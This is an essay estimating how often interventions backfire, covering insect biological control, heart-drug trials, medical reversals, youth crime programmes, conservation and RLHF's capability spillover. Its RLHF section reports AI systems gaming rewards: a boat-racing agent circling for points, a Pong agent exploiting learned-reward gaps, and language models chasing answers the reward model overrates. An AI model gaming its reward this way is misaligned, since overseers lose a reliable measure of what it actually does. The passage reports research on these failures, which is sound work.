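The famous disasters show that biological control can do great harm, but not how often it does. To estimate that, we need a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a stated class of past cases. We therefore have to count the ordinary releases too, including the thousands that hardly anyone remembers.

### Most releases did nothing

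BIOCAT, a database maintained by the agricultural research organisation CABI, lists insects released to control insect pests. Its records to the end of 2010 cover 6,158 introductions of 2,384 species against 588 pests. The released insects established in 32.6% of introductions, and in the rest they died out or left no record of surviving. In 10.1% of all introductions, they controlled the pest well enough that growers rarely or never needed other methods afterwards.

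The figures for one large region are similar. Seehausen, Afonso and colleagues (2021), in *Classical biological control against insect pests*, analysed 780 introductions in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East. They found that 32% led to establishment, 18% had some useful effect on the pest, and 11% achieved complete control. They consider the global 10% conservative because it includes many poorly designed programmes.

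Success looks more common if we count pests instead of attempts. People made about ten introductions per pest on average, often in different countries, and controlled 172 of the 588 pests, or 29%, in at least one place.

Success also looks more common when the people running the programmes describe the results. *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, a July 2026 review of Latin America and the Caribbean, drew on accounts by researchers in each country. By those accounts, 88% of the foreign parasitoids that established helped to reduce a pest, and so did 78% of the foreign predators. In BIOCAT's records for the same region, the figure for all established insects is 45%. The two sources cover somewhat different releases, but BIOCAT's ratings are based on measurements, unlike most of the researchers' accounts.

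Even by the highest estimates of harm, a release that fails usually has no effect. If all we know is that a programme failed, it probably wasted money rather than made things worse.

### How the rate falls as the threshold rises

Records of agents released against weeds are the best for comparing thresholds of harm, because plants don't move and damage to them is fairly easy to see. Hinz and colleagues counted 457 agents released up to 2008. Sixty of them (13.1%) had attacked some plant other than the target weed, and 42 (9.2%) had attacked a native one. Eighteen (3.9%) caused sustained attack. Only two (0.4%) seemed able to reduce a plant population, and both were thistle weevils: *Rhinocyllus conicus*, which reduced Platte thistle in Nebraska, and *Larinus planus*. The same review of the same agents therefore gives a rate of harm thirty times higher at the loosest threshold than at the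 strictest.

The loosest threshold gives similar results for other groups. Hajek and colleagues cite one study in which 16% of 313 parasitoids introduced to North America attacked insects other than their targets, and another in which 22% of 243 agents released in Hawaii did the same. Most of these attacks are trivial, so the percentages alone don't show that biological control is reckless.

Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, graded the damage on a five-step scale adapted from New Zealand's risk assessments:

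- **Minimal:** the agent occasionally feeds on the plant but rarely develops on it.
- **Minor:** it damages fewer than half the plants, seasonally, and they recover.
- **Moderate:** it keeps a population going on the plant and affects the plant's reproduction across a population.
- **Major:** it kills plants, and the effect on the population is easy to detect.
- **Massive:** plants die before they can reproduce, and the population declines rapidly.

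Of 512 weed agents, 469 had no recorded effect on other plants. The worst recorded effect was minimal for 33 agents, minor for six, and moderate or worse for four (0.8%). All the serious damage was to cacti and thistles, and the only massive case was the cactus moth's attack on the semaphore cactus in Florida. No crop suffered more than minimal damage.

Both reviews found that serious harm is rare, but they list different agents as causing it. Both include the two weevils. Suckling and Sforza add the cactus moth and a third thistle weevil, though they admit that this weevil's effect may be less than moderate. Hinz and colleagues discuss the moth separately because it reached Florida from the Caribbean. When the count is this low, a decision about one insect can change the rate by half. Chance adds more uncertainty, since two cases in 457 are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere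 from about 0.05% to 1.6%, even if nobody missed a case.

The 0.4% and 0.8% figures both exclude indirect effects. Suckling and Sforza listed four possible cases of these separately, and regarded two of them, the knapweed gall flies' effect on mice and the tamarisk beetle's effect on nesting birds, as still unproven. In a third case, the celebrated St John's wort beetle cleared the weed, but in some places other foreign weeds, including yellow starthistle, replaced it. They rated this harm as moderate to major.

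### Ten harmful agents, divided by what?

In 2018 two biological control researchers published a list of insects, snails and vertebrates released as control agents. It includes only the ten agents with well-documented effects on populations of native species, most of which had been tested in field experiments. Three are vertebrates (the mongoose, the mosquitofish and the cane toad) and one is a snail (the rosy wolfsnail). Four are insects released against weeds (the thistle weevil, the two knapweed gall flies and the bitou bush fly). The other two are parasitoids released against insects (the wasp *Cotesia glomerata* and the fly *Compsilura concinnata*).

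They compared these with 283 targets (226 insect pests and 57 weeds) that insect agents had controlled at least partly in at least one country. They concluded that far fewer than 1% of introductions had done harm. That is right for one choice of denominator, but other choices can give very different rates for the same ten agents.

| Harmful agents | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 insects | About 7,700 releases | 0.08% |
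| 6 insects | About 2,500 releases that established | 0.24% |
| 6 insects | About 2,800 species released | 0.2% |
| 2 insects released against insects | 2,384 species | 0.08% |
| 4 insects released against weeds | 416 species | 1.0% |
| 6 insects | 283 pests and weeds controlled | 2.1% |
| All 10 agents | 283 pests and weeds controlled | 3.5% |

The 7,700 releases are BIOCAT's 6,158 plus the 1,517 in the weed review, a few of which involved mites or fungi. Assuming that a third of them established, as in BIOCAT, gives about 2,500 establishments.

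The first row is the least useful because the list includes each harmful agent once, however many countries it damaged, whereas the 7,700 total includes every agent once for each country that received it. If the vedalia beetle is released in a fiftieth country and does no harm, the total grows, but we learn little about the risk of a new agent. Dividing the number of harmful species by the number of species released avoids this mismatch and gives about one in 500.

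The last two rows instead compare harms with successes. People controlled about 47 pests and weeds for every insect on the harmful list. The 3.5% is less consistent because its harms include toads and snails, while its successes include only those by insects.

Releases against weeds look about twelve times as risky as releases against insects. Some of that difference may be real, but much of it probably comes from where people looked. The decline of a native moth is easier to miss than a decline in thistles, which an ecologist can count in the same plot every summer. Hajek and colleagues cite a wider review of more than 2,000 agents released against insects and their relatives, which found measured effects on native wildlife from eight of them. That is about 0.4%, several times the rate in the table. The eight include wasps that displaced native wasps and two ladybirds that displaced native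 ladybirds.

The list excludes the cactus moth in Florida because nobody deliberately released it there. It also excludes the harlequin ladybird in Europe because people released it for temporary control, although it then established itself. Adding both would raise the insect rate from 0.2% to about 0.3%.

None of these figures measures how often biological control reversed sign. *Compsilura*, for example, attacks at least 200 native species of moths and butterflies, but it also controlled the brown-tail moth, an invasive pest in the United States.

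### Why vertebrates and snails need their own rate

Vertebrates and snails account for four of the ten harmful agents but only a tiny share of all releases. Nobody has a reliable count of the vertebrate and snail species tried. Even if it were a hundred, four harmful ones would make a rate of 4%, about twenty times the rate for insects, and the true rate is probably higher.

Latin America and the Caribbean show the same contrast. People introduced two foreign vertebrates there for pest control, the cane toad and the mongoose, and both did harm. The mongoose reduced the number of rats, but it also ate birds, reptiles and amphibians, damaged crops and carried rabies. Of the 114 foreign invertebrate predators, only the harlequin ladybird was reported to have done harm, with native ladybirds declining in four countries. No harm was reported from any of the 338 foreign parasitoids.

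A single rate of harm for all of these would make a wasp that attacks one kind of caterpillar look more dangerous than it is, and a toad look far safer than it is. The difference in risk comes mostly from diet, but people also released many of these animals on islands, where the native species had never faced a similar predator.

The result for parasitoids is less reassuring than it looks, because only 43% of the 338 species, about 145, are known to have established. If 2% of established parasitoids did serious harm, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 145 (0.98¹⁴⁵ ≈ 0.05). So even with perfect monitoring, finding no serious harm in 145 species would rule out only rates above about 2%. The monitoring was far from perfect, as the review acknowledges.

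### How much harm has nobody noticed?

All these counts leave out harm that nobody recorded. A simple correction uses the chance that someone would notice harm if it occurred:

True rate = observed rate ÷ chance of noticing

If people notice half of all harmful cases, an observed rate of 0.4% implies a true rate of 0.8%. The true rate would be 2% if they notice a fifth of cases and 4% if they notice a tenth.

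The chance that harm would have been noticed is hard to know. Lynch (2001), in *Insect biological control and non-target effects*, reports that only 1.5% of insect introductions against insects had any data on what the agent attacked in the field. Even fewer had data on how many other insects it killed. Extrapolating from the few well-documented cases, Lynch estimated that 10% or less of introductions had changed the population of a species other than the target. This estimate includes changes much smaller than the ones on the list of ten.

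Researchers tend to study agents they already suspect of doing harm, and people can notice a disaster without a formal survey. Dividing 0.4% by 1.5% therefore doesn't show that about a quarter of all agents do serious harm.

Defenders of the low figures rely on that last point. Suckling and Sforza accept that some effects have gone unseen but doubt that many serious, lasting ones have. They put the safety record of biological weed control at more than 99% over 150 years. Hinz and colleagues also believe that people would have noticed major damage, especially to rare plants, at least in the countries that do the most biological control.

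This argument is reasonable for a cactus in Florida, but much weaker for a small brown moth in a rainforest. In a remote swamp forest in Hawaii, researchers collected caterpillars of 58 species of moths and butterflies and reared the parasitoids from them. Species introduced for biological control, mainly against farm pests, made up 83% of the parasitoids, and native species only 3%. In several of the moth and butterfly species, parasitoids had attacked about a quarter of the caterpillars. That could be enough to reduce a population, but the survey could not show whether it had. Without the survey, few people would have known that the introduced parasitoids had reached the forest.

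The 99% figure also counts an agent as safe if it never established. In New Zealand, about 36% of weed agents failed to establish. If the same share failed worldwide, the four harmful agents came from about 330 that established, not 512, and the rate of serious harm rises from 0.8% to 1.2%.

Critics point out that reviewers have left whole kinds of harm out of the count. *Risks of biological control for conservation purposes* argues that methods for assessing indirect effects are at an early stage, and that assessors do not routinely consider whether an agent will spread beyond its intended range. The criticism has some force, since the gall flies had indirect effects and the cactus moth spread beyond its intended range. But the possibility of an indirect effect is not evidence that one occurred. Suckling and Sforza cite a search in New Zealand that found no harm from native predators and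 parasites that had grown more common by feeding on agents released against weeds.

New Zealand's surveys also offer a rough check on the size of the correction. Eight weed agents are known to attack other plants there, which is 16% of the 50 released but 24% of the 33 that researchers have systematically surveyed. Counting only the surveyed agents therefore raises the rate by a factor of about 1.5, far less than ten, although the researchers were looking for any attack on other plants, not for falling populations.

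Closer study can also reduce the apparent harm. When researchers measured what was killing Hawaii's native koa bugs, they found that a parasitic fly was a minor cause at many sites, though it could wipe out local groups. Critics of biological control had often blamed the fly for the bug's decline. The evidence against *Compsilura* is stronger but still patchy. In one Massachusetts study it killed 69–81% of the caterpillars that researchers had put out in the woods from two native giant silk moth species, but it killed fewer than 10% of a related species' caterpillars on Cape Cod.

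A correction factor between two and ten seems reasonable for serious harm. The lower end suits agents released against weeds in well-studied countries, and the upper end suits insects released against other insects, because hardly anyone has followed up on those releases.

### A rare harm can still be a large one

A count of cases gives each one equal weight, however much harm it did. The list of ten includes both the rosy wolfsnail, which biologists link to an estimated 134 extinctions, and the bitou bush fly, which reduced some local insect populations.

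The successes are just as uneven. The cassava mealybug, a sap-sucking insect from South America, invaded Africa and threatened widespread food shortages, because cassava is a staple crop there. A parasitic wasp, also from South America, brought it under control. IAASTD, an international assessment of agricultural science, calls the programme a noteworthy example of biological control and says it led to extensive training of African scientists and to national programmes against other invasive pests. In BIOCAT's count, the mealybug is one of 172 pests controlled.

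Whether biological control has done more good than harm depends on the size of its successes and harms as well as how often they occur. Suppose a fraction *s* of releases succeed, each doing an average amount of good *B*, and a fraction *h* do serious harm, each doing an average amount *H*. Releases do more good than harm on average if *sB* is greater than *hH*, or equivalently if *H*/*B* is less than *s*/*h*. With a success rate of 10% and a harm rate of 0.2%, the average harm would have to be more than 50 times as large as the average success for the practice to do net damage. If the true harm rate is 4%, it would only have to be more than 2.5 times as large. So if harms tend to be larger than successes, the correction for unnoticed harm could determine whether biological control has been worthwhile overall.

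Nobody can estimate *H* and *B* with much confidence, because a few extreme cases dominate both averages and there is no common unit for comparing a secure cassava harvest with the loss of tree snails in the Society Islands. The permanence of extinction is a good reason to give it extra weight, but deaths in a food shortage are permanent too.

Only a small part of the record avoids that problem by comparing benefits to native species with harms to native species. Van Driesche (2010) found 70 projects meant to protect nature, 49 against invasive plants and 21 against insects.

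### A defensible range

Between 0.2% and 0.8% of the insect species released are documented to have seriously harmed a native population, depending on the review used and the doubtful cases accepted. Multiplying a middle figure of 0.4% by a correction factor of two to ten gives 0.8–4%. With a little added for indirect effects, a fair estimate is that 1–5% of released insect species have seriously reduced a native species somewhere. Lynch's ceiling of 10% is compatible with this estimate because it includes smaller changes.

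Sign reversal must be less common, because some of those insects did more good than harm. If about half did, which is a guess, the rate of reversal is roughly 0.5–2.5%. This range describes the whole historical record, and the rate for insects that have passed modern screening is probably near the bottom of it or lower. An insect that has already become established is two or three times as risky as one that has not yet been released, because most released insects die out.

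The evidence on vertebrates and predatory snails is too selective for us to estimate what percentage of releases did harm. But anyone planning to release one of these animals with a broad diet should expect it to do harm unless there is a strong reason to think otherwise.

Releasing insects is much riskier where the target has close native relatives. Every serious case that Suckling and Sforza found involved a plant in the same genus as the weed. When releases against weeds led to attacks on other plants, the attacks affected native plants in 87% of cases in North America, which has many native thistles and cacti, compared with 48% in Australia. The risk is also higher when a released insect becomes abundant without controlling its target, as the knapweed gall flies did for decades.

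Biological control agents can also do harm in countries where nobody released them. Hinz and colleagues found that 67 weed agents had spread to such countries, on their own or by accident. Fourteen of them (21%) attacked plants other than their target weeds there, compared with 13% of deliberately released agents. Part of the gap may exist because insects that spread well also thrive, but nobody had assessed the risk to plants in those countries before the insects arrived.

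## How often interventions do harm in medicine, social policy and conservation

People who released insects rarely kept comparable sites free of them, so the estimate that 0.5–2.5% of released insect species did net harm depends on a guess about how much damage went unnoticed. Doctors, criminologists and some conservationists have run studies with control groups, which make harm much easier to detect. Harm appears more often in these studies than in the record of insect releases, although part of the difference comes from how each field defines harm.

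### Heart drugs that fixed the warning sign

Many people have extra, early heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore widely prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. Researchers enrolled people with at least six extra beats an hour who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. After confirming that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, they randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

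Of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 63 (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) taking a placebo, according to the medical digest NEJM Journal Watch. The researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989. They kept testing a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

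Doctors measured the extra beats as a proxy for survival, the outcome they cared about. If the beats were only a symptom of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have been useless, but that would not explain why deaths more than doubled. The drugs must also have done something dangerous that doctors could not detect by counting extra beats.

Doctors could hardly have noticed the extra deaths without a trial. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them. A parasitic wasp that doubled the death rate of a scarce native moth would be at least as hard to spot, which is a reason to take the larger corrections for unnoticed harm seriously.

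People can also apply a clear result too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's warning to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

### Useless treatments and harmful ones

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 "medical reversals" in 3,017 randomised trials. A medical reversal is a finding that a practice already in use is no better than an older or lesser alternative, so the count includes useless treatments as well as harmful ones. Reversals made up 13% of all the trials, but 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which could not count as reversals. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the share was 24%. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* reports that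 an earlier survey of a single journal, *A decade of reversal* (2013), put that share at 40%.

The 2019 survey does not say how many of the 396 were harmful, but it summarises 20 of them. In four of these, patients did significantly worse on the outcome the treatment was meant to improve:

- People with an inflamed eye who received a drug implant had poorer sight after seven years than those who took drugs for the whole body.
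- Dieters with wearable activity trackers lost 3.5 kg, while those without them lost 5.9 kg.
- After cardiac arrest, 3.1% of patients treated with an automatic chest-compression device left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% of those treated by hand.
- Heart bypass patients were more likely to die within five years if surgeons had operated on a beating heart.

Another three practices failed to achieve their aim and caused more complications. Compression stockings did not prevent blood clots after a stroke, for example, and 5% of the patients who wore them had adverse events, compared with 1% of those who did not. A treatment with no benefit and real side effects does net harm, so between four and seven of the 20 practices were harmful. Herrera-Perez and colleagues chose the examples for variety, not at random, but if the same share held for all 396, about 5–8% of the established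 practices tested would have left patients worse off than the alternative.

An intervention that does worse than the alternative can still be better than nothing. The dieters with trackers still lost weight, and the eye implant may well be better than no treatment. The bypass result is uncertain, because another large trial among the 20 found no difference between the two kinds of surgery.

Harm is easier to count in intensive care, because the trials share a clear outcome, death. Santacruz, Pereira and colleagues (2019) collected 212 multi-hospital trials that reported deaths among critically ill adults. The treatment significantly reduced deaths in 27 trials (13%), increased them in 16 (7%) and made no clear difference in 170 (80%), with one trial counted twice. If none of the treatments had any effect, chance would still have produced about five significant results in each direction, so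 perhaps 11 of the 16 harmful results are real. Small trials probably missed other harms, since *Mortality in multicenter critical care trials* found that larger trials were more likely to show harm.

Some of the successes corrected earlier harm. Six of the 27 trials that reduced deaths tested ways to protect patients' lungs from damage by mechanical ventilators. *A Systematic Review and International Web-Based Survey of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mura, Musu and Sardo, 2019) lists 12 treatments that increase deaths according to trials that do not contradict one another. Two of them, the steroid methylprednisolone and the blood protein albumin, were treatments for brain injury.

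Evidence on harm is less complete across medicine as a whole. In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues sampled 1,567 treatments from a large library of systematic reviews. Only 5.6% had high-quality evidence that they worked. The reviews had measured harms for 577 of the treatments and found significant evidence of harm for 127, which is 22% of those measured and 8% of the full sample. Neither figure is a rate of net harm, because a treatment with side effects can still do more good than harm.

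### Programmes for young offenders

Scared Straight programmes take teenagers who have begun to break the law into high-security prisons to meet inmates, hoping to frighten them out of crime. The criminologist Anthony Petrosino and others pooled seven randomised trials and found that the odds of reoffending were about 70% higher for teenagers who had made the visits than for those who had not. *Juvenile delinquency, welfare, justice and therapeutic interventions* reports similarly poor outcomes for military-style boot camps, and evidence that appearing in juvenile court itself leads to more offending. Curfews and probation seem to be ineffective rather than harmful.

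Gentler programmes can do harm too. In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, researchers paired about 500 boys by background and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. Counsellors visited the chosen boys for about five years on average and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps. When the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men thirty years later, those who had received help were no less likely to have become criminals, and they were more likely to have committed a second crime, to show signs of alcoholism and to have died young. Yet most of them remembered the programme as helpful, so judging it by their opinions alone would have made it look like a success.

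These cases are famous because they are surprising, and they are not typical. *The 40-year debate* (Pappas and Dent, 2021) combined 48 reviews of programmes for young offenders and found that reoffending fell slightly on average, with a correlation of −0.09. In two equal groups where half of all the young people reoffend, that would mean 45.5% reoffending with a programme and 54.5% without one. Results varied widely by type of programme, so a substantial minority could have done harm despite the small average benefit, but we can't work out the size of that minority from the average.

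### Website changes

Software companies run far more randomised experiments than doctors do. They show a new version of a page to randomly chosen users and the old version to others. Ron Kohavi, who led this work at Microsoft, and the business scholar Stefan Thomke reported in 2017 that about a third of Microsoft's experiments had positive results, a third neutral and a third negative. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, only 10–20% had positive results.

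The developers had expected most of these changes to help, so it is sobering that a third did harm. But that third includes very small harms, because a test on millions of users can detect a tiny drop in clicks. The rate is high partly because the company can reverse a change the same day, so it tests changes more freely than anyone would test releasing a species such as the cane toad.

### Conservation with and without a control group

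*The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024) gathered 186 studies that tracked biodiversity over time with and without a conservation action. The studies contained 665 comparisons, each using one measure, such as the abundance of one species.

| With the action, biodiversity | Without the action, it | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | Did less well | 45.4% |
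| Declined | Declined faster | 20.6% |
| Improved | Improved more | 11.6% |
| Declined | Did better | 20.6% |
| Changed by some amount | Changed by the same amount | 1.8% |

Langhammer and colleagues found that conservation did better than inaction in 66% of comparisons and worse in 32%. The 32% greatly overstates how often conservation did harm, because they counted any difference, however small. If conservation had no effect, random variation would make about half of the comparisons look good and half look bad. Many of the bad results therefore probably come from actions that had no effect, or from useful ones that coincided with a poor year. A single project can also be counted as both better and worse than inaction if it helped one species and hurt another.

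Some of the harm was real, though. In the United States, herbicides sprayed on invasive plants harmed native wildflowers. In India, people who pulled up an invasive alga helped it spread. Seahorses became scarcer in marine reserves off New South Wales because the reserves had more octopuses and other predators, though that hardly means the reserves failed.

*Evaluating unintended consequences of intentional species introductions and eradications* (Pearson et al., 2021) reviewed 111 cases in which people deliberately added or removed a species for conservation, ranging from biological control to rewilding. Of these cases, 51% had only intended outcomes, 26% had both intended and unintended outcomes, and 10% had only unintended outcomes. The last group is the closest to sign reversal, but some unintended effects were trivial, so 10% is not a rate of net harm.

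Most of the unintended outcomes had simple causes. Direct effects of the added or removed species accounted for 68%, simple indirect effects for 25%, and more complicated pathways for only 7%. This should make harm easier to predict, and *Preventing a series of unfortunate events* (Clark-Wolf, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) suggests using ecological models to look for such effects beforehand. But simple effects are also the easiest to find. Studies that examined more of the interactions between species reported unintended outcomes more often, so the true share of complicated pathways may be well above 7%.

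Novak, Phelan and Weber reached a much more favorable conclusion in Revive & Restore's special journal issue, *Intended Consequences*. They reviewed 125 years of American projects that moved plants and animals for conservation. Of the 1,013 species and subspecies moved, they found only one that had caused a loss of biodiversity, and that loss was limited to a small area. Such moves also played a key part in the recovery of 14 of the 47 species and subspecies that the US government had taken off its endangered list.

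That is a harm rate of 0.1%, hundreds of times lower than the 32% in the comparisons with inaction. But the two rates measure harm very differently. Novak and colleagues looked for recorded losses of biodiversity, and a project with no control group and little follow-up would rarely produce such a record. Revive & Restore, which promotes genetic technology in conservation, also describes the issue as a "deliberate counterweight" to worries about unintended consequences. Even so, a disaster on the scale of the rosy wolfsnail would have been hard to overlook, so large harms from these projects seem to be rare.

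### Why the rates differ so much

The choice of what to test explains some of the difference. Doctors are more likely to run a trial of an established treatment if they already doubt it, which would make the reversal rate higher among tested treatments than among all treatments. Funding can have the opposite effect. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) found 64 reversals among 495 cancer trials of established practices, or 13%. Industry helped to pay for 41% of the trials that found reversals, compared with 78% of cancer trials in general. Companies may have little reason to test a product that is already selling. The reversed practices had been in use for a median of nine years.

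Judging an intervention by a proxy tends to hide its harms. The heart drugs worked in every patient in the trial when judged by whether they reduced extra heartbeats. The early entomologists who checked only whether a pest had declined were also using a proxy.

The state of the system before anyone intervenes matters as well. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher asked how often a random change would improve an organism that is already well adapted. Suppose the organism has *n* traits and is a distance *d* from the best possible combination of them. The chance that a random change of size *r* brings it closer to the best combination is roughly

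1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 traits, a change one-fiftieth the size of the remaining distance helps 46% of the time. A change one-fifth of that distance helps 16% of the time, and a change two-fifths of it helps only 2% of the time. A healthy body is close to its best state, so a large random change to it is nearly always bad. Treatments are not random, and a sick patient has more room to improve, but the same logic may explain why Google and Bing had fewer successful experiments than Microsoft as a whole. Their engineers had already spent years tuning those pages.

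These reasons for caution don't apply to pests. Mosquitoes evolved to survive and breed, which is not what people want from them, so a random change to their biology usually hurts them and helps us. On this view, people who worry about meddling with a complex system should first ask whether it was serving their goal.

That argument is good for the pest but weaker for the species around it. The knapweed flies did damage knapweed, but the harm came through mice. Whether an ecosystem is tuned to anything is also disputed. Yasha Rohwer and Emma Marris, writing in the Revive & Restore issue, argue that ecosystems change too much to have an integrity that people could damage. They may be right about ecosystems as a whole, but individual species are adapted to the enemies they evolved with. Hawaii's slow-breeding tree snails could sustain their numbers only because nothing like the wolfsnail hunted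 them.

Returning a missing species should therefore be safer and easier to predict than adding a new one. Yellowstone National Park had spent part of the twentieth century with wolves and part without them before officials prepared to bring them back. Doug Smith and Rolf Peterson later checked 51 outcomes against the official forecast and found that 78% of the predictions were correct.

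## Training from human feedback: an alignment method that built products

Doctors learned from a placebo-controlled trial that their heart drugs were killing people. Nobody can rerun the last ten years of AI development without a particular piece of safety research, so people who suspect that such research backfired have to argue about what would have happened otherwise. One such argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. Safety researchers developed RLHF to get AI to do what people want, but it also helped turn language models (AI systems that generate text) into popular products.

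### Learning a score from people

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score, called a reward. This works badly if the programmer picks the wrong score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by going in circles instead of finishing the race. For a task like giving helpful answers, nobody knows how to write down the right score, so RLHF learns one from people.

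Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this in three steps with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. First, contractors wrote good answers to a set of requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the model wrote several answers to each request and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The scores are meant to predict people's choices:

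Chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%. In the last step, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People don't have to read these answers, which keeps the cost down.

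The reward model is an imperfect copy of people's taste. Two contractors agreed about which answer was better only about 73% of the time, and the reward model correctly predicted the choices of contractors it had not learned from about 70% of the time. A language model that chases the score hard enough will find answers that the reward model overrates. To limit this, the training subtracts a penalty for drifting from the model that the first step produced:

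Adjusted score = *r* − β log(*p*new / *p*old)

Here *p*old and *p*new are the probabilities of the answer under the old model and the model being trained, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, was worried about AI safety from the start. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) looks back at a 2016 essay in which he argued that people might build very powerful AI from ordinary machine learning without ever finding out how to align it.

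A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that human feedback could train modern systems cheaply. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and Google's AI lab DeepMind, hoped to reduce the risk of AI systems pursuing badly specified goals. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons of short video clips, made in less than an hour. About 5,000 comparisons, enough to teach a system an Atari game, would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

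Some systems exploited gaps in what they had learned. In one test on Pong, the researchers replaced the human judges with automatic comparisons based on the game's real score, and collected them only at the start of training. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up extremely long rallies.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI then applied the method to language models and called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. When asked to answer only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The added training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

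Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. They saw this as good news for safety, since developers may refuse to adopt a safety method that makes their product worse. Their result is also a clear case of capability spillover. InstructGPT also became better at following bad instructions, and when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

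OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it in November 2022. Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google rushed to release a rival chatbot.

### Days, weeks or months

Critics within the AI safety community argued that RLHF had sped up the race towards dangerous AI and hidden problems that developers would otherwise have had to fix properly. Christiano (2023) defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published two months after ChatGPT came out.

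He argued that RLHF added little to the value of AI products at the time, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. RLHF would matter more later, he argued, but others would have developed it by then anyway. In a footnote he later added, he made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

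He also thought the work had laid the groundwork for better methods. One of these is debate, which needs the same tools for learning from people because AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong with it.

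Christiano posted the defence on the forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that RLHF was almost the only real difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He later cited a UBS estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, making it the fastest-growing consumer app in history.

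Christiano at first thought the $10 billion figure was unreasonable, but accepted it as plausible once Habryka explained that he was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion. They then estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive.

| Source of estimate | Cause | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks |
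| Habryka | ChatGPT's release | 8–16 weeks |
| Habryka, counting only RLHF's half | RLHF's part in ChatGPT | 4–8 weeks |

The last row is half the row above it. All these figures are guesses, but they show that the two sides disagreed less about ChatGPT than their tone suggested. Habryka's figures are higher mainly because he thought ChatGPT's money would go more directly into building powerful AI than most AI investment does. He also worried about effects that an estimate in weeks leaves out, such as drawing Google and Microsoft into a race and making AI harder to regulate.

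The harm also depends on which weeks the world lost. Christiano pointed out that few people were working on AI risk in 2018, so losing a week of that period did little harm. That is fair if RLHF only moved the whole sequence of events forward. But if the extra money also makes progress faster later, the lost weeks come from the period just before AI becomes dangerous, when Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen.

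He also replied that holding back useful products would let people underestimate AI for longer and lead to a more sudden jump later. This is plausible, but as another commenter objected, it assumes that nobody would use the extra time to prepare or to agree on a slower pace.

### Who else would have built it?

Christiano's defence depends heavily on what would have happened without his work. Researchers had been training systems on human ratings since at least 2011, and after 2017 anyone could read how to do it with modern systems. By 2021, other groups were also training language models to follow instructions. Christiano expected John Schulman, whose team he believed built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good without his help.

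But Habryka said that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in the nearly two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also thought Schulman cared enough about safety that a forceful argument might have stopped him. This suggests RLHF was less inevitable than Christiano believed, although other labs may have had no reason to build it until someone showed how popular a chatbot could be.

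Ouyang and colleagues' results count against Christiano on how good a substitute for human feedback would have been. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to an equally large model trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. Two models trained on public collections of tasks, the main alternative at the time, did slightly worse than the imitation model.

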